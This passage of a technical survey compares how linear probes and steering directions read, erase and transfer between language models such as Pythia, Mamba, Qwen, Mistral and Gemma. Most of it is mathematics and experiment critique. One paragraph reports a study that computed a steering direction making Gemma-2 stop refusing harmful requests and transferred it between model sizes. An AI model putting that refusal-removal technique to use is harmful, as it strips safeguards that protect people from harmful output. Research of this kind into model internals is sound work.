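On brackets, Pythia's loss is larger than Mamba's (0.92 against 0.71), but subtracting the loss from deleting random directions makes Mamba's larger (0.61 against 0.50). Jiang attributes the high random loss to the size of the deletion, which removes a third of the stream. Size can't be the whole explanation, because an equally large random deletion caused almost no loss on parity. The number of possible answers probably matters too. Deleting a random third of the dimensions leaves, on average, two thirds of the signal along any one direction. A weakened signal can still have the right sign, which is enough to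 tell odd from even, but a count from 0 to 10 requires finer distinctions.

The random subspaces matched the probes' subspaces in dimension but not necessarily in variance. A stricter control would delete directions that carry as much variance as the erased ones. Jiang did this for single directions, and the matched controls never worsened performance by more than 0.4%. Near the end of the fine-tuned Mamba, deleting up to 32 of the highest-variance directions also did little harm, so variance alone is an unlikely explanation there. The same control with 256 directions would show whether variance explains the effect of the erasure.

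### The most readable block is not the most fragile

Jiang also deleted a single probe direction after each block in turn. Since the information survives this, the loss measures how much the model relies on one particular way of encoding the answer. On brackets, the loss peaked well before probe accuracy did:

| Fine-tuned model | Best block for the probe | Loss there | Block with the largest loss | Loss there |
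|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 of 12 | 19% | 8 of 12 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 of 24 | 4% | 10 of 24 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 of 24 | 0.7% | 20 of 24 | 46% |

The pattern does not extend to the other tasks. On parity and permutations, Pythia's largest loss was under 4% and came at the last block, where its probe was also most accurate. In Mamba, no block had a loss clearly larger than that from a random direction.

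Jiang's measurements do not explain the gap between the two peaks, but two features of these networks may contribute. A change after the last block affects only the output at the same token, while a change in the middle also disturbs every later block and reaches later tokens through attention or recurrence. Each block can also add another copy of the answer to the residual stream, which makes the answer easier for a probe to read and reduces the effect of erasing any one copy.

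Another experiment on Mamba supports the second explanation. Jiang replaced the stream after block 23 at one token with the stream from a sequence that had a different answer. This moved the output for the new answer 97.5% of the way to its normal value on parity and 98.4% on brackets. The stream at that token therefore contains nearly everything that determines the output, even though deleting the probe's direction there has little effect.

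Choosing the "best" block by probe accuracy can also be arbitrary. Every small model reached 100% on brackets at two or more consecutive blocks, so tiny differences determined which block ranked highest. In the small Mamba, that was block 3 in two runs and block 4 in the other two. Deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 12 to 14% at block 3 and had no effect at block 4. Averaging the four runs would have made the models look inconsistent, although only the choice of block had changed. Jiang's rule of taking the first block within half a point of the maximum avoids this.

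### Equal accuracy from different computations

Measuring accuracy and loss on a common scale can show that parity is linearly readable near the end of both Mamba and Pythia, and that deleting the directions that carry it harms both models far more than deleting random ones. Both results could hold even if the two models compute parity differently.

In Jiang's small models, probes after the last block read parity almost perfectly in the Transformer, Mamba and the LSTM on sequences of 40 tokens. On sequences of 120 tokens, the LSTM still gave the right answer every time, but Mamba's accuracy was 77% and the Transformer's was 67%, so the models must have computed parity differently. Mamba also relied on a component that the Transformer doesn't have, a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. Small Mamba models trained without it were 12.6 percentage points less accurate on permutations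 and 6.8 points less accurate on parity, with no significant change on brackets.

Even within one model, a probe may read directions that have little to do with those the computation uses. *When and How Long?* (2026) reports this in language models that calculate the time between calendar dates. Deleting the directions from which a probe read the day of the year did not affect the answers, but deleting a different four-dimensional subspace at the same layer destroyed performance. The angle between the two subspaces was no smaller than expected by chance. Jiang's criticism applies to the first deletion, which may have left the date readable elsewhere, but the second shows that the computation depended on directions other than those the probe had found.

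Mamba and Pythia also differed in where in the network an answer became readable. In the fine-tuned models, probes could read the bracket count within Pythia's first few blocks, whereas in Mamba it became readable gradually. On parity, Pythia's probe accuracy rose steadily with depth, while most of Mamba's rise came late. Jiang tried to turn this contrast into a rule and used it to predict the results for three new tasks, but none of the predictions held for both architectures.

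Differences in training can also look like differences in architecture. In a follow-up with 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba, Jiang trained the models to report how many brackets were open and used probes to test whether they also represented the type of the most recent bracket still open. At first, the probe was close to chance in Pythia and 81% accurate in Mamba, but the models had not learned the task equally well. When Jiang compared them at similar task accuracy, the probes scored 84 to 86% in Pythia and 85 to 87% in Mamba.

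## Moving a set of probes from one model to another

Researchers who use separate probes have to train them on labelled examples for every new model. Lee and Kondor examine whether probes trained on one model can be moved to another using only unlabelled text. They argue that only the parts of the two activation spaces that affect the probes' scores have to match.

### Directions that do not affect any score

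Let H be a model's activation space, and let W be a matrix whose k rows are the weights of k linear probes. The probes' scores for an activation h are Wh, plus constant offsets that can be ignored here. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the scores by Wv. The vectors that change nothing form a subspace,

K(V) = {v in H : Wv = 0},

where V is the set of probes together with all their weighted sums. The probe-visible quotient, written H/K(V), treats two activations as the same element if their difference lies in K(V), which means that every probe gives them the same score. The dimension of the quotient is the rank of W, or the number of linearly independent probes.

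Suppose that two models, one with three dimensions and one with four, each have a probe for plural subjects and a probe for past tense:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural probe | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Past-tense probe | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 1) |
| K(V) | multiples of (1, 0, −1) | sums of multiples of (0, 1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −2) |
| Dimension of the quotient | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
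| Two activations with scores (1, 2) | (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, −2, 2) |

All four activations in the last row have the same pair of scores, (1, 2). Any linear combination of the plural and past-tense probes can also move between the models. For example, the plural probe plus three times the past-tense probe is (1, 3, 1) in model 1 and (6, 1, 1, 3) in model 2. The probe (1, 0, 0) in model 1 cannot move this way, because it gives different scores to (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1), which are the same point in the quotient.

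### Why the two quotients match

A probe gives every text a score, so it defines a function from texts to numbers. Lee and Kondor assume that the two models' probes, together with weighted sums of those probes, define the same set of functions. They also assume that no probe with nonzero weights gives every text a score of zero.

The quotients must then match. In model 1, V is spanned by k linearly independent probes. Each defines the same function as some probe in model 2, and those k matching probes are independent and span model 2's set. Every activation in either model can be represented by its list of scores on that model's k probes. Two activations have the same list exactly when they are the same element of the quotient. Because the probes are independent, every list of k numbers belongs to some vector in H. Each quotient is therefore a copy of the same k-dimensional space, and a text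 has the same list in both models.

Starting from k different probes changes the lists in both models by the same invertible matrix, so the correspondence between the quotients stays the same. The models' widths don't affect it either, because any extra dimensions fall into K(V).

Unlike the linear-head theorem for final states, this result applies to any layer and does not require equal logits. But it assumes that both models make the same properties linearly readable, which is much of what a researcher would want to find out. Real models can satisfy this assumption only approximately, and the theorem does not determine how closely Qwen and Mistral, or Pythia and Mamba, do so.

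### How to transfer the probes

The practical procedure has four steps:

1. Train the probes on the source model with labelled texts, and stack their weights into W.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition W = UΣRᵀ. Keep the columns of R whose singular values exceed a thousandth of the largest, and make them the rows of a matrix Q. The source's quotient coordinates are z = Qh₁.
3. Run both models on the same unlabelled texts, and fit a ridge map T that predicts z from the receiving model's activation h₂.
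4. To apply a source probe w to the receiving model, compute (Qw)·(Th₂).

Moving a probe from a source model to a receiving model uses a map in the opposite direction, from the receiving model's representations to the source's. Sadeghi and Becker derive the same rule for probes. The method uses no labels for the receiving model and trains no new probes on it.

This procedure is closely related to an ordinary full-space map. Let M be the ridge map that predicts the source's whole activation from h₂, with the same penalty. The ridge solution is linear in whatever it predicts, so predicting Qh₁ instead of h₁ gives T = QM. The transferred score is therefore

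(Qw)·(QMh₂) = (QᵀQw)·(Mh₂).

The matrix QᵀQ projects w onto the span of the probes in the set. If w lies in that span, the projection leaves it unchanged, and the score is the same as with the full-space map. If w lies partly outside the span, the procedure removes the part outside it and transfers the rest. So the quotient only restricts which probes the map can transfer in full, and does not improve the map between the models.

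### Near-duplicate probes

Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version of the theorem for models whose probe scores agree only roughly. The error in the quotient coordinates is at most the mismatch between the scores divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of W. Near-duplicate probes can make that singular value very small, which makes the bound loose.

If two probes have weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the only way to recover the second coordinate of an activation from their scores is to subtract the first score from the second and divide by 0.01. An error of 0.01 in one score then becomes an error of 1 in the coordinate.

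The practical procedure avoids most of this problem because it computes z directly from the source's activations and discards directions with tiny singular values. Lee and Kondor tested it with five probes for safety-related properties and sentiment. On one receiving model, adding up to four near-copies of existing probes left the mean AUROC at 0.897. Replacing probes with near-copies of others lowered it, to 0.855 when 75% were near-copies. Keeping even the tiniest directions lowered it only slightly further, to 0.853, so the drop came almost entirely from losing independent probes rather than from numerical instability.

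### Simulated activations

The clearest test used artificial data with a known right answer. Lee and Kondor drew eight random numbers for each example and embedded them in a 64-dimensional source space and a 128-dimensional receiving space. They added 56 nuisance dimensions to each space, and these varied independently in the two models. They trained five probes, each on a different direction in the space of the eight shared numbers.

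They then transferred probes for three new properties. Two were weighted sums of the five original directions, so the set covered them. The other was at right angles to all five. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, for which chance is 0.5:

| Method | Covered properties | Uncovered property |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient | 0.991 | 0.519 |
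| Full-space map | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Eight directions with the most variance | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Eight random directions | 0.574 | 0.567 |

Keeping the directions with the most variance fails because most of them are nuisance directions. The quotient handles the nuisance as well as the full-space map does, but probe accuracy on the uncovered property falls to chance. That property was part of the eight shared numbers, so both models contained it and the full-space map correctly transferred it.

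Lee and Kondor also rotated a property gradually out of the span of the five probes. At 45 degrees the quotient's accuracy was 0.753, compared with 0.991 for the full-space map. For normally distributed data, two probes at an angle θ agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180° of the examples, which is 0.75 at 45 degrees. The quotient's accuracy stayed within about 0.03 of this prediction at every angle they report. So the loss comes from deleting part of the probe, and would occur even with a perfect map between the models.

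### From Qwen to Mistral

For real models, Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B, a Transformer from Alibaba. Five were for toxicity, jailbreaking (attempts to make a model break its rules), harmful content, sentiment, and the categories of a content-moderation dataset. The other six were for kinds of harm such as violence. They read the last token's activation, three quarters of the way through the model, and fitted the maps on about 21,000 distinct unlabelled texts. As a control, they also transferred the probes to a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with random weights. The table shows AUROC:

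| Property | Qwen2.5-7B itself | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Random weights | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 | – |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

The last column shows a classifier that Lee and Kondor trained on labeled texts, using counts of words and word pairs instead of any model's activations. It is a more useful comparison than the random network, whose last-token vector may contain little usable information about earlier words. The word-count classifier does better than the transferred probes on jailbreaking and moderation, so those two results are little evidence that Qwen and Mistral have anything in common beyond vocabulary. The sentiment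 result is the best evidence of a shared representation, because the transferred probe is far better than the word-count classifier and almost as good as the original probe.

The toxicity result is stronger evidence than it appears from the table. Lee and Kondor removed all test examples that contained any of the 50 most predictive words. On the remaining examples, the AUROC from word counts fell to 0.751, while the probe transferred to Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.969.

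The unlabelled text must be relevant to the probes. A map to Qwen2.5-3B fitted only on film reviews transferred sentiment at 0.966 but toxicity at 0.596 and jailbreaking at 0.523. The number of texts mattered too. With 100 texts, the mean AUROC over the five properties was 0.734, and with the full set it was 0.864. (That experiment used a larger set of probes, with more overlap between them.)

The choice of layer also made a large difference. Across 16 pairs of layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, the mean AUROC ranged from 0.593 to 0.925. The worst results came from an early layer of Qwen.

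### Probes for properties outside the set

To measure how well a set of probes covers another probe w, Lee and Kondor use the in-span fraction,

‖Qw‖² / ‖w‖²,

which is the share of w's squared length that lies in the span of the set. It is 1 for a probe in the set and 0 for one at right angles to all of them. They computed it for probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B but left out of the set, then transferred those probes to Mistral by both methods:

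| Property left out | Probes in the set | In-span fraction | AUROC, quotient | AUROC, full-space map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 8 | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit | 8 | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Harmful overall | 8 | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 0.001 | 0.490 | 0.972 |
| Moderation | 10 | 0.019 | 0.757 | 0.820 |
| Jailbreaking | 10 | 0.170 | 0.922 | 0.669 |
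| Toxicity | 10 | 0.181 | 0.636 | 0.926 |

The full-space map was better for six of the seven properties. The exception was jailbreaking, where deleting 83% of the probe's squared length raised its AUROC from 0.669 to 0.922, evidently because the deleted part had transferred badly. Lee and Kondor suggest that the remaining part works because jailbreaking attempts tend to resemble toxic and harmful texts.

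The in-span fraction is a poor guide to individual cases. In another test with 12 probes in the set, privacy violation had a higher in-span fraction (0.206) than jailbreaking (0.161). Yet when transferred to Mistral through the quotient, the privacy violation probe had an AUROC of 0.470, no better than chance, while the jailbreaking probe had 0.927. Across 18 properties, the in-span fraction correlated with AUROC on Mistral at 0.80, but this mostly reflects the difference between the 11 properties in the set, which therefore had a fraction of 1, and the 7 outside it.

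The measure also depends on the source model's arbitrary coordinates. In the three-dimensional example, the probe (1, 0, 0) has an in-span fraction of 0.5. If we multiply the third coordinate of every activation by 10 and divide the third weight of every probe by 10, all scores stay the same, but the in-span fraction rises to 0.99. A fraction of 1 stays at 1 under any such change of coordinates, but a low fraction may change. This conflicts with the paper's main argument that probing methods should not depend on the choice of coordinates. A measure based on how well the set's scores predict the new probe's scores on real text would avoid this problem.

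### Disagreement over what counts as failure

Lee and Kondor consider the full-space map's success on uncovered properties a risk. They call it a silent failure when a probe's in-span fraction is below 0.05 but the full-space map transfers it to all three receiving models with an AUROC of at least 0.75. This happened for 5 of 21 properties with all 11 probes in the set, and for 8 with only five probes.

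Lee and Kondor worry that someone without labels for the receiving model could not have known that these probes would work. A transferred probe might respond to something that merely accompanies the property in the test data, and then fail in use. Transferring only supported probes would be safer, but they estimate that this would lower AUROC by 1 to 3 percentage points for the properties that pass the threshold.

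"Silent failure" is an odd name for a classifier that performed well on labelled test data. The in-span fraction compares a source probe with other source probes, so it contains no information about the receiving model. Researchers need the new probe to compute the fraction, so they could add that probe to the set. The fraction would then be 1 and the warning would disappear, although nothing about the receiving model had changed. The transferred scores would be those of the full-space map.

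For the same reason, poor transfer through the quotient doesn't show that the receiving model lacks the property. The sentiment probe fell to 0.490 on Mistral because the projection had deleted 99.9% of the probe's squared length. The full-space result of 0.972 shows that Mistral's activations contain the information. Applying the projected probe to Qwen would separate the loss caused by the deletion from the loss caused by moving between models.

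A researcher who wants both accuracy and a warning that the transfer may be unreliable can use the full-space map and report the in-span fraction. A more direct check is to run both models on new unlabelled text from the intended use and compare the transferred scores with the source probe's scores. Close agreement would show that the map preserves this probe on this kind of text, whether or not other probes cover it, but not that the source probe is correct.

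Bakker and Louizos use "failure" in a more usual sense, counting a transfer as failed if the probe performs badly on the receiving model even though one trained on that model does well. Their probes predicted whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem would be correct. When they moved these probes to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was 0.52 to 0.53, while probes trained on that model scored about 0.79. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. Transfer worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on those about programming languages and human languages. On those, retraining the probe on the same features restored its performance.

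In both cases the receiving model contained the information, but the transferred weights did not read it correctly. The in-span fraction is not designed to detect this failure, which can occur even in a probe with a fraction of 1, as it did for the jailbreaking probe on Mistral with all 11 probes in the set. Bakker and Louizos propose looking instead at how well the reference texts cover the new data. They found that transfer between two safety datasets was worse in the direction where the new texts were further from the reference texts, but they leave a proper predictor of failure to future work.

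### What would change with Mamba

Lee and Kondor did not test an SSM. They describe the transfer from Qwen to Mistral as crossing architectures, but both models are Transformers. Several assumptions would be less likely to hold in a transfer between Mamba and Pythia.

The theorem applies only if the same properties are linearly readable from both models at the chosen place. Lee and Kondor read a whole text's toxicity or sentiment from the residual stream at its last token. In Mamba, some of that information may instead be in the recurrent state, which *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* describes as a compression of the earlier text. Under the theorem, H could be the recurrent state, or the state and the stream together. But one layer's state in Mamba-130M has 24,576 numbers, and Lee and Kondor used 21,000 distinct texts, which is too few to determine a unique linear map from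 that state.

The procedure also requires a linear map from Mamba's activations to the probes' coordinates in Pythia. Gabriel and colleagues found that linear maps involving Mamba matched texts well, but a map can identify the right text without preserving its toxicity score. Jiang's bracket counts became readable early in Pythia but only gradually in Mamba, so probes transferred between layers at the same relative depth might fail where another pair of layers would work.

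A fair test of probe transfer would try many pairs of layers, choose among them without using the final test data, and transfer probes in both directions. It would compare the transferred probes with a baseline that uses only word counts and with probes trained on the receiving model's own activations. If the transferred probes failed where the receiving model's own probes succeeded, the problem would lie in the map or the choice of layers, not in information missing from the receiving model's activations.

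## Moving probe directions and steering directions between models

Lee and Kondor moved probes from Qwen to Mistral with a map from Mistral's activations to Qwen's. Moving a steering direction from Qwen to Mistral requires a map from Qwen's activations to Mistral's, because the direction has to change Mistral's activations, not just read them.

### Two transfer rules

Suppose that a researcher has fitted a map in each direction between model A and model B:

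h_B ≈ M h_A + b
h_A ≈ N h_B + c

(Vectors are columns here, so matrices multiply from the left.)

Steering model A adds a displacement δ to its activation h_A. The forward map sends h_A to M h_A + b and h_A + δ to M h_A + Mδ + b. The offset b cancels in the difference, so the steering direction for B is Mδ.

A probe w turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. To use it on B, the researcher converts B's activation into A's space and reads it there:

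w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw, which uses the transpose of the reverse map. The constant w·c adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change how the probe ranks texts.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens if the researcher mixes up the rules. Model A stores grammatical number on its first axis (1 for plural, −1 for singular) and tense on its second (1 for past, −1 for present). Model B stores number plus twice the tense on its first axis, and tense on its second. M then has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and N has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). In A, the direction (1, 0) is used both to read number and to change it. A singular sentence in the past tense is (−1, 1) in A and (1, 1) in B. Making it plural in A requires adding (2, 0).

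| | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number probe for B | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Its score for the sentence | −1 (singular) | 1 (plural) |
| Steering vector for B | (2, 0) | (2, −4) |
| Steered activation, converted back to A | (1, 1): plural, past | (9, −3): plural, present |

With the wrong rule, the probe misclassifies the sentence, and the steering vector changes its tense as well as its number.

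The two rules coincide when the map from A to B is a rotation or reflection R. The reverse map is then Rᵀ, whose transpose is R, so a probe and a steering direction that are the same vector in A remain the same vector in B. A uniform change of scale affects only their lengths, so a Procrustes map always leaves them pointing the same way. A ridge map can stretch some directions more than others, which can make the probe and the steering direction point in quite different directions in B.

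### Sparse autoencoders need both rules

Chen and colleagues used both rules to move sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes within one family. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, much as a set of probes would, and the decoder adds up one direction per active feature. To use model A's autoencoder on model B, a researcher can convert B's activation to A's space, run the autoencoder, and convert the result back. Both conversions are affine, so the reverse map can be merged into the encoder's weights and the forward map into the decoder's.

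Transferring the autoencoders from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M raised the share of variance they failed to explain from 0.17 to 0.52, and transferring them from Gemma-2 2B to 9B raised it from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of this loss occurs because a narrower model's features can't span all of a wider model's dimensions.

The transferred weights were more useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, training from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch. This figure includes the computation used to fit the maps but assumes that the smaller model's autoencoder already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that training the smaller model's autoencoder takes about two thirds as much computation as training the larger model's, so training it for this purpose alone would use more computation than it saves.

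### Steering a model into another language

Chen and colleagues also moved steering directions between Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They computed each direction from the difference between a model's mean activations on English and on another language, then checked how often the steered model answered 163 English prompts in that language. The table gives a selection and the average over all 20 languages:

| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
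|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Average of 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

Transfer failed most clearly for Greek, since both models respond well to their own Greek directions. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on OpenWebText, a mostly English collection of web pages, and transfer worked better for languages more common in it. This may be another case of a linear map failing on text its training examples barely covered.

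The French result shows a problem with judging a transferred direction against the receiving model's own. In the 9B model, the transferred direction worked nearly eight times as often as the model's own direction, but only because the model's own direction hardly worked. Chen and colleagues capped such ratios at 1, which makes this case look like an ordinary success.

Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues computed these directions at the end of chat-formatted prompts, and they suspect the cause is the markers that separate chat turns, which were absent from the maps' training data.

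### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a general explanation for such transfers. They hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map approximately converts the activations at some layer of one into those at some layer of the other. They propose that there is a large common set of features, which each model projects linearly into its own space. The map would undo the first model's projection and then apply the second's. But a projection into fewer dimensions generally cannot be undone, so a common set of features doesn't guarantee an accurate map unless the first model keeps everything that the second represents.

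The steering evidence comes from Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each model, Bello and colleagues computed a direction that makes it stop refusing harmful requests, then transferred that direction to the other model. The transferred direction had much the same effect as the receiving model's own, both from 2B to 9B and from 9B to 2B. They averaged over only 15 responses at each steering strength.

They also steered the 9B model on multiple-choice questions, once with its own direction and once with a transferred one, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. The two sets of preferences correlated highly across questions. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because both sets come from the same model answering the same questions, and they would correlate perfectly at zero steering strength whatever the directions were.

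Another of their tests provides almost no support. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's dictionary of 16,384 autoencoder features to the 2B model's, and reported a total error of about 114, far lower than the error for random matrices. If each dictionary entry has length one, as is usual, the 2B dictionary has a total length of √16,384 = 128, so the map leaves (114/128)², or 79%, of its squared length unexplained. With 3,584 input dimensions, least squares would leave about 78% unexplained even if the two dictionaries were unrelated. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger.

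Their formula for a transferred steering direction also contradicts the displacement rule, because it adds the map's offset, giving Mδ + b instead of Mδ. The offset is the same for every behaviour, and it doesn't change sign when δ does. If b is long compared with Mδ, the transferred directions for "refuse more" and "refuse less" will point almost the same way.

### Why the best probe is not the best steering direction

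Researchers often use a probe's direction for steering within a single model, which requires no alignment map. This can work poorly because a good probe also corrects for variation unrelated to the property it detects.

Suppose that y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, that n is unrelated noise, and that a model's activation is

h = (y + n, n).

The probe (1, −1) subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers y exactly. But the mean activations of true and false statements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so only the first coordinate differs between them. Steering along (1, −1) changes the second coordinate as much as the first, even though the second contains no information about truth. The mean difference, (2, 0), is therefore a better direction for steering, although it is less accurate as a probe.

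Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Let Δμ be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance of activations within the classes. Their directions are

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

A small λ corrects strongly for variation within the classes. As λ grows, the direction w_λ approaches the mean difference, turning from (1, −1) to (1, 0) in the two-dimensional example.

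The experiments used two properties, the truth of answers to TruthfulQA questions and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. To compare steering fairly, the strength of each direction was adjusted until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. The steering effect was then measured as the shift in the model's preference for true over false answers, or for positive over negative words.

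In all six combinations of model and property, the best probe had a λ near the average within-class variance per dimension, and the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction near the probing optimum had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness barely worked as a probe (AUROC 0.596) but still steered the model.

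The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27 to 56% better. Much of this advantage came from using full reviews for the probe and shortened ones for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, but the best probe and the best steering direction still differed.

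### Transfers between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker then fitted ridge maps between the three models on Wikipedia sentences, without labels for truth or sentiment. They moved probes and mean differences between every ordered pair of models and compared them with the receiving model's own. As a control, they moved each direction by the wrong rule. The table shows the results for truthfulness. A value of 1 means that a moved probe is as far above chance as the receiving model's own probe, or that a moved steering direction has the same effect as the receiving model's own direction.

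| Transfer | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

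The choice of rule mattered most when Gemma was involved. With the wrong rule, probes moved into Gemma performed close to chance, and steering directions moved out of it had no useful effect. A Procrustes map, for which the rules are the same, moved probes about as well as the correct ridge rule in 10 of the 12 cases (six transfers for each of two properties). Sadeghi and Becker did not use it for steering.

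Across both properties, transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance, and transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect. Steering directions kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker decided before the experiment to count a role as strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. Nine cases were inconclusive by these criteria, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma had a strongly shared probe direction and a weakly shared steering direction. Two sentiment transfers into Qwen were strongly shared in both roles.

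Part of the gap between probing and steering also comes from measuring probes by AUROC, which changes little near its maximum. A probe that loses a third of the separation between the classes can still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by separation, probes kept 65 to 79% and beat steering in nine of the 12 cases. These cases are also not independent, since they all involve the same three models. Still, the same tendency appeared for a third property, whether the model would fail to answer a trivia question correctly. Probes kept 89 to 96% of their performance, while steering directions kept 30 to 79% of their effect on how often the model declined to answer questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

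The fitting method may favour probes over steering directions. Moving a probe by ridge regression amounts to predicting its score from the receiving model's activation, which ridge regression does well. A steering direction has to produce the right effect through all the receiving model's later layers. The maps were also less accurate on the truth and sentiment texts (R² of 0.13 to 0.47) than on Wikipedia sentences (0.48 to 0.70), so some of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

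The angle between a transferred direction and the receiving model's own direction poorly predicted how well the transferred direction steered. The two sentiment directions moved into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Most of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a vector can steer sentiment well without being closely aligned with it.

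### The Jacobian lens

All the directions so far came from labelled texts. The Jacobian lens instead uses the model itself to obtain a direction for every word in its vocabulary. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow use this method to compare models and credit it to Gurnee and colleagues (2026).

A small change δ to the residual stream at some layer changes the final activations by approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian). The lens averages J over many texts and token positions, and includes the effect on later tokens. If u_t is the readout row for word t, the word's logit then changes in proportion to

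u_t·(Jδ) = (Jᵀu_t)·δ.

The vector v_t = Jᵀu_t is the word's direction at that layer. Of all small changes to the activations of the same length, a change along v_t raises the word's logit the most on average. Two models can each have such a direction for the same word even if their coordinates differ, so their shared vocabulary provides thousands of matched pairs of directions for fitting a map between the models.

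The phrase "of the same length" matters because lengths depend on the coordinates. Suppose v_t is (1, 1), and we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10 and adjust the later layers to compensate. The word's direction becomes (0.1, 1), but the old push along (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), and the cosine between them is only about 0.2. Murphy and Brostow use v_t for steering, but it follows the probe rule because it is a formula for the change in a logit. The probe and steering rules agree only if the change of coordinates is a rotation, up to scale.

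They fitted maps between 17 language models from five families, on the directions of 6,000 words, and tested them on 300 other words in 56 ordered pairs of models. All 17 models were Transformers. For each test word, they steered the receiving model with the converted direction and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. A push towards "dog", for example, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They then correlated these side effects with those of the receiving model's own direction for the word:

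| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, with each model's axes rescaled | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ridge between readout rows only | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Murphy and Brostow report that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering, by which they mean that the rotation's correlations are 92% of the ridge map's. The figure does not measure steering strength, and the rotation steered at least as strongly as the ridge map. In the middle layers, the rotation made the intended word the top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the ridge map and 98.2% for the receiving model's own direction.

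The last row of the table is a useful baseline because it leaves out everything the layers compute between the chosen point and the output. Models trained on similar text already arrange their readout rows in similar ways. Murphy and Brostow also used CKA to compare the arrangement of word directions, and found a similarity of 0.78 between families in late layers. When they gave every block random weights but kept the trained readouts, the similarity was still 0.57. The trained blocks therefore add to the similarity, but much of it comes from the vocabulary.

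A rotation can also have a weak effect even when it achieves a high percentage of the best linear map's effect. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, the rotation achieved 84 to 85% of the ridge map's effect, but only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

### Why a rotation can work when the theorem allows any linear map

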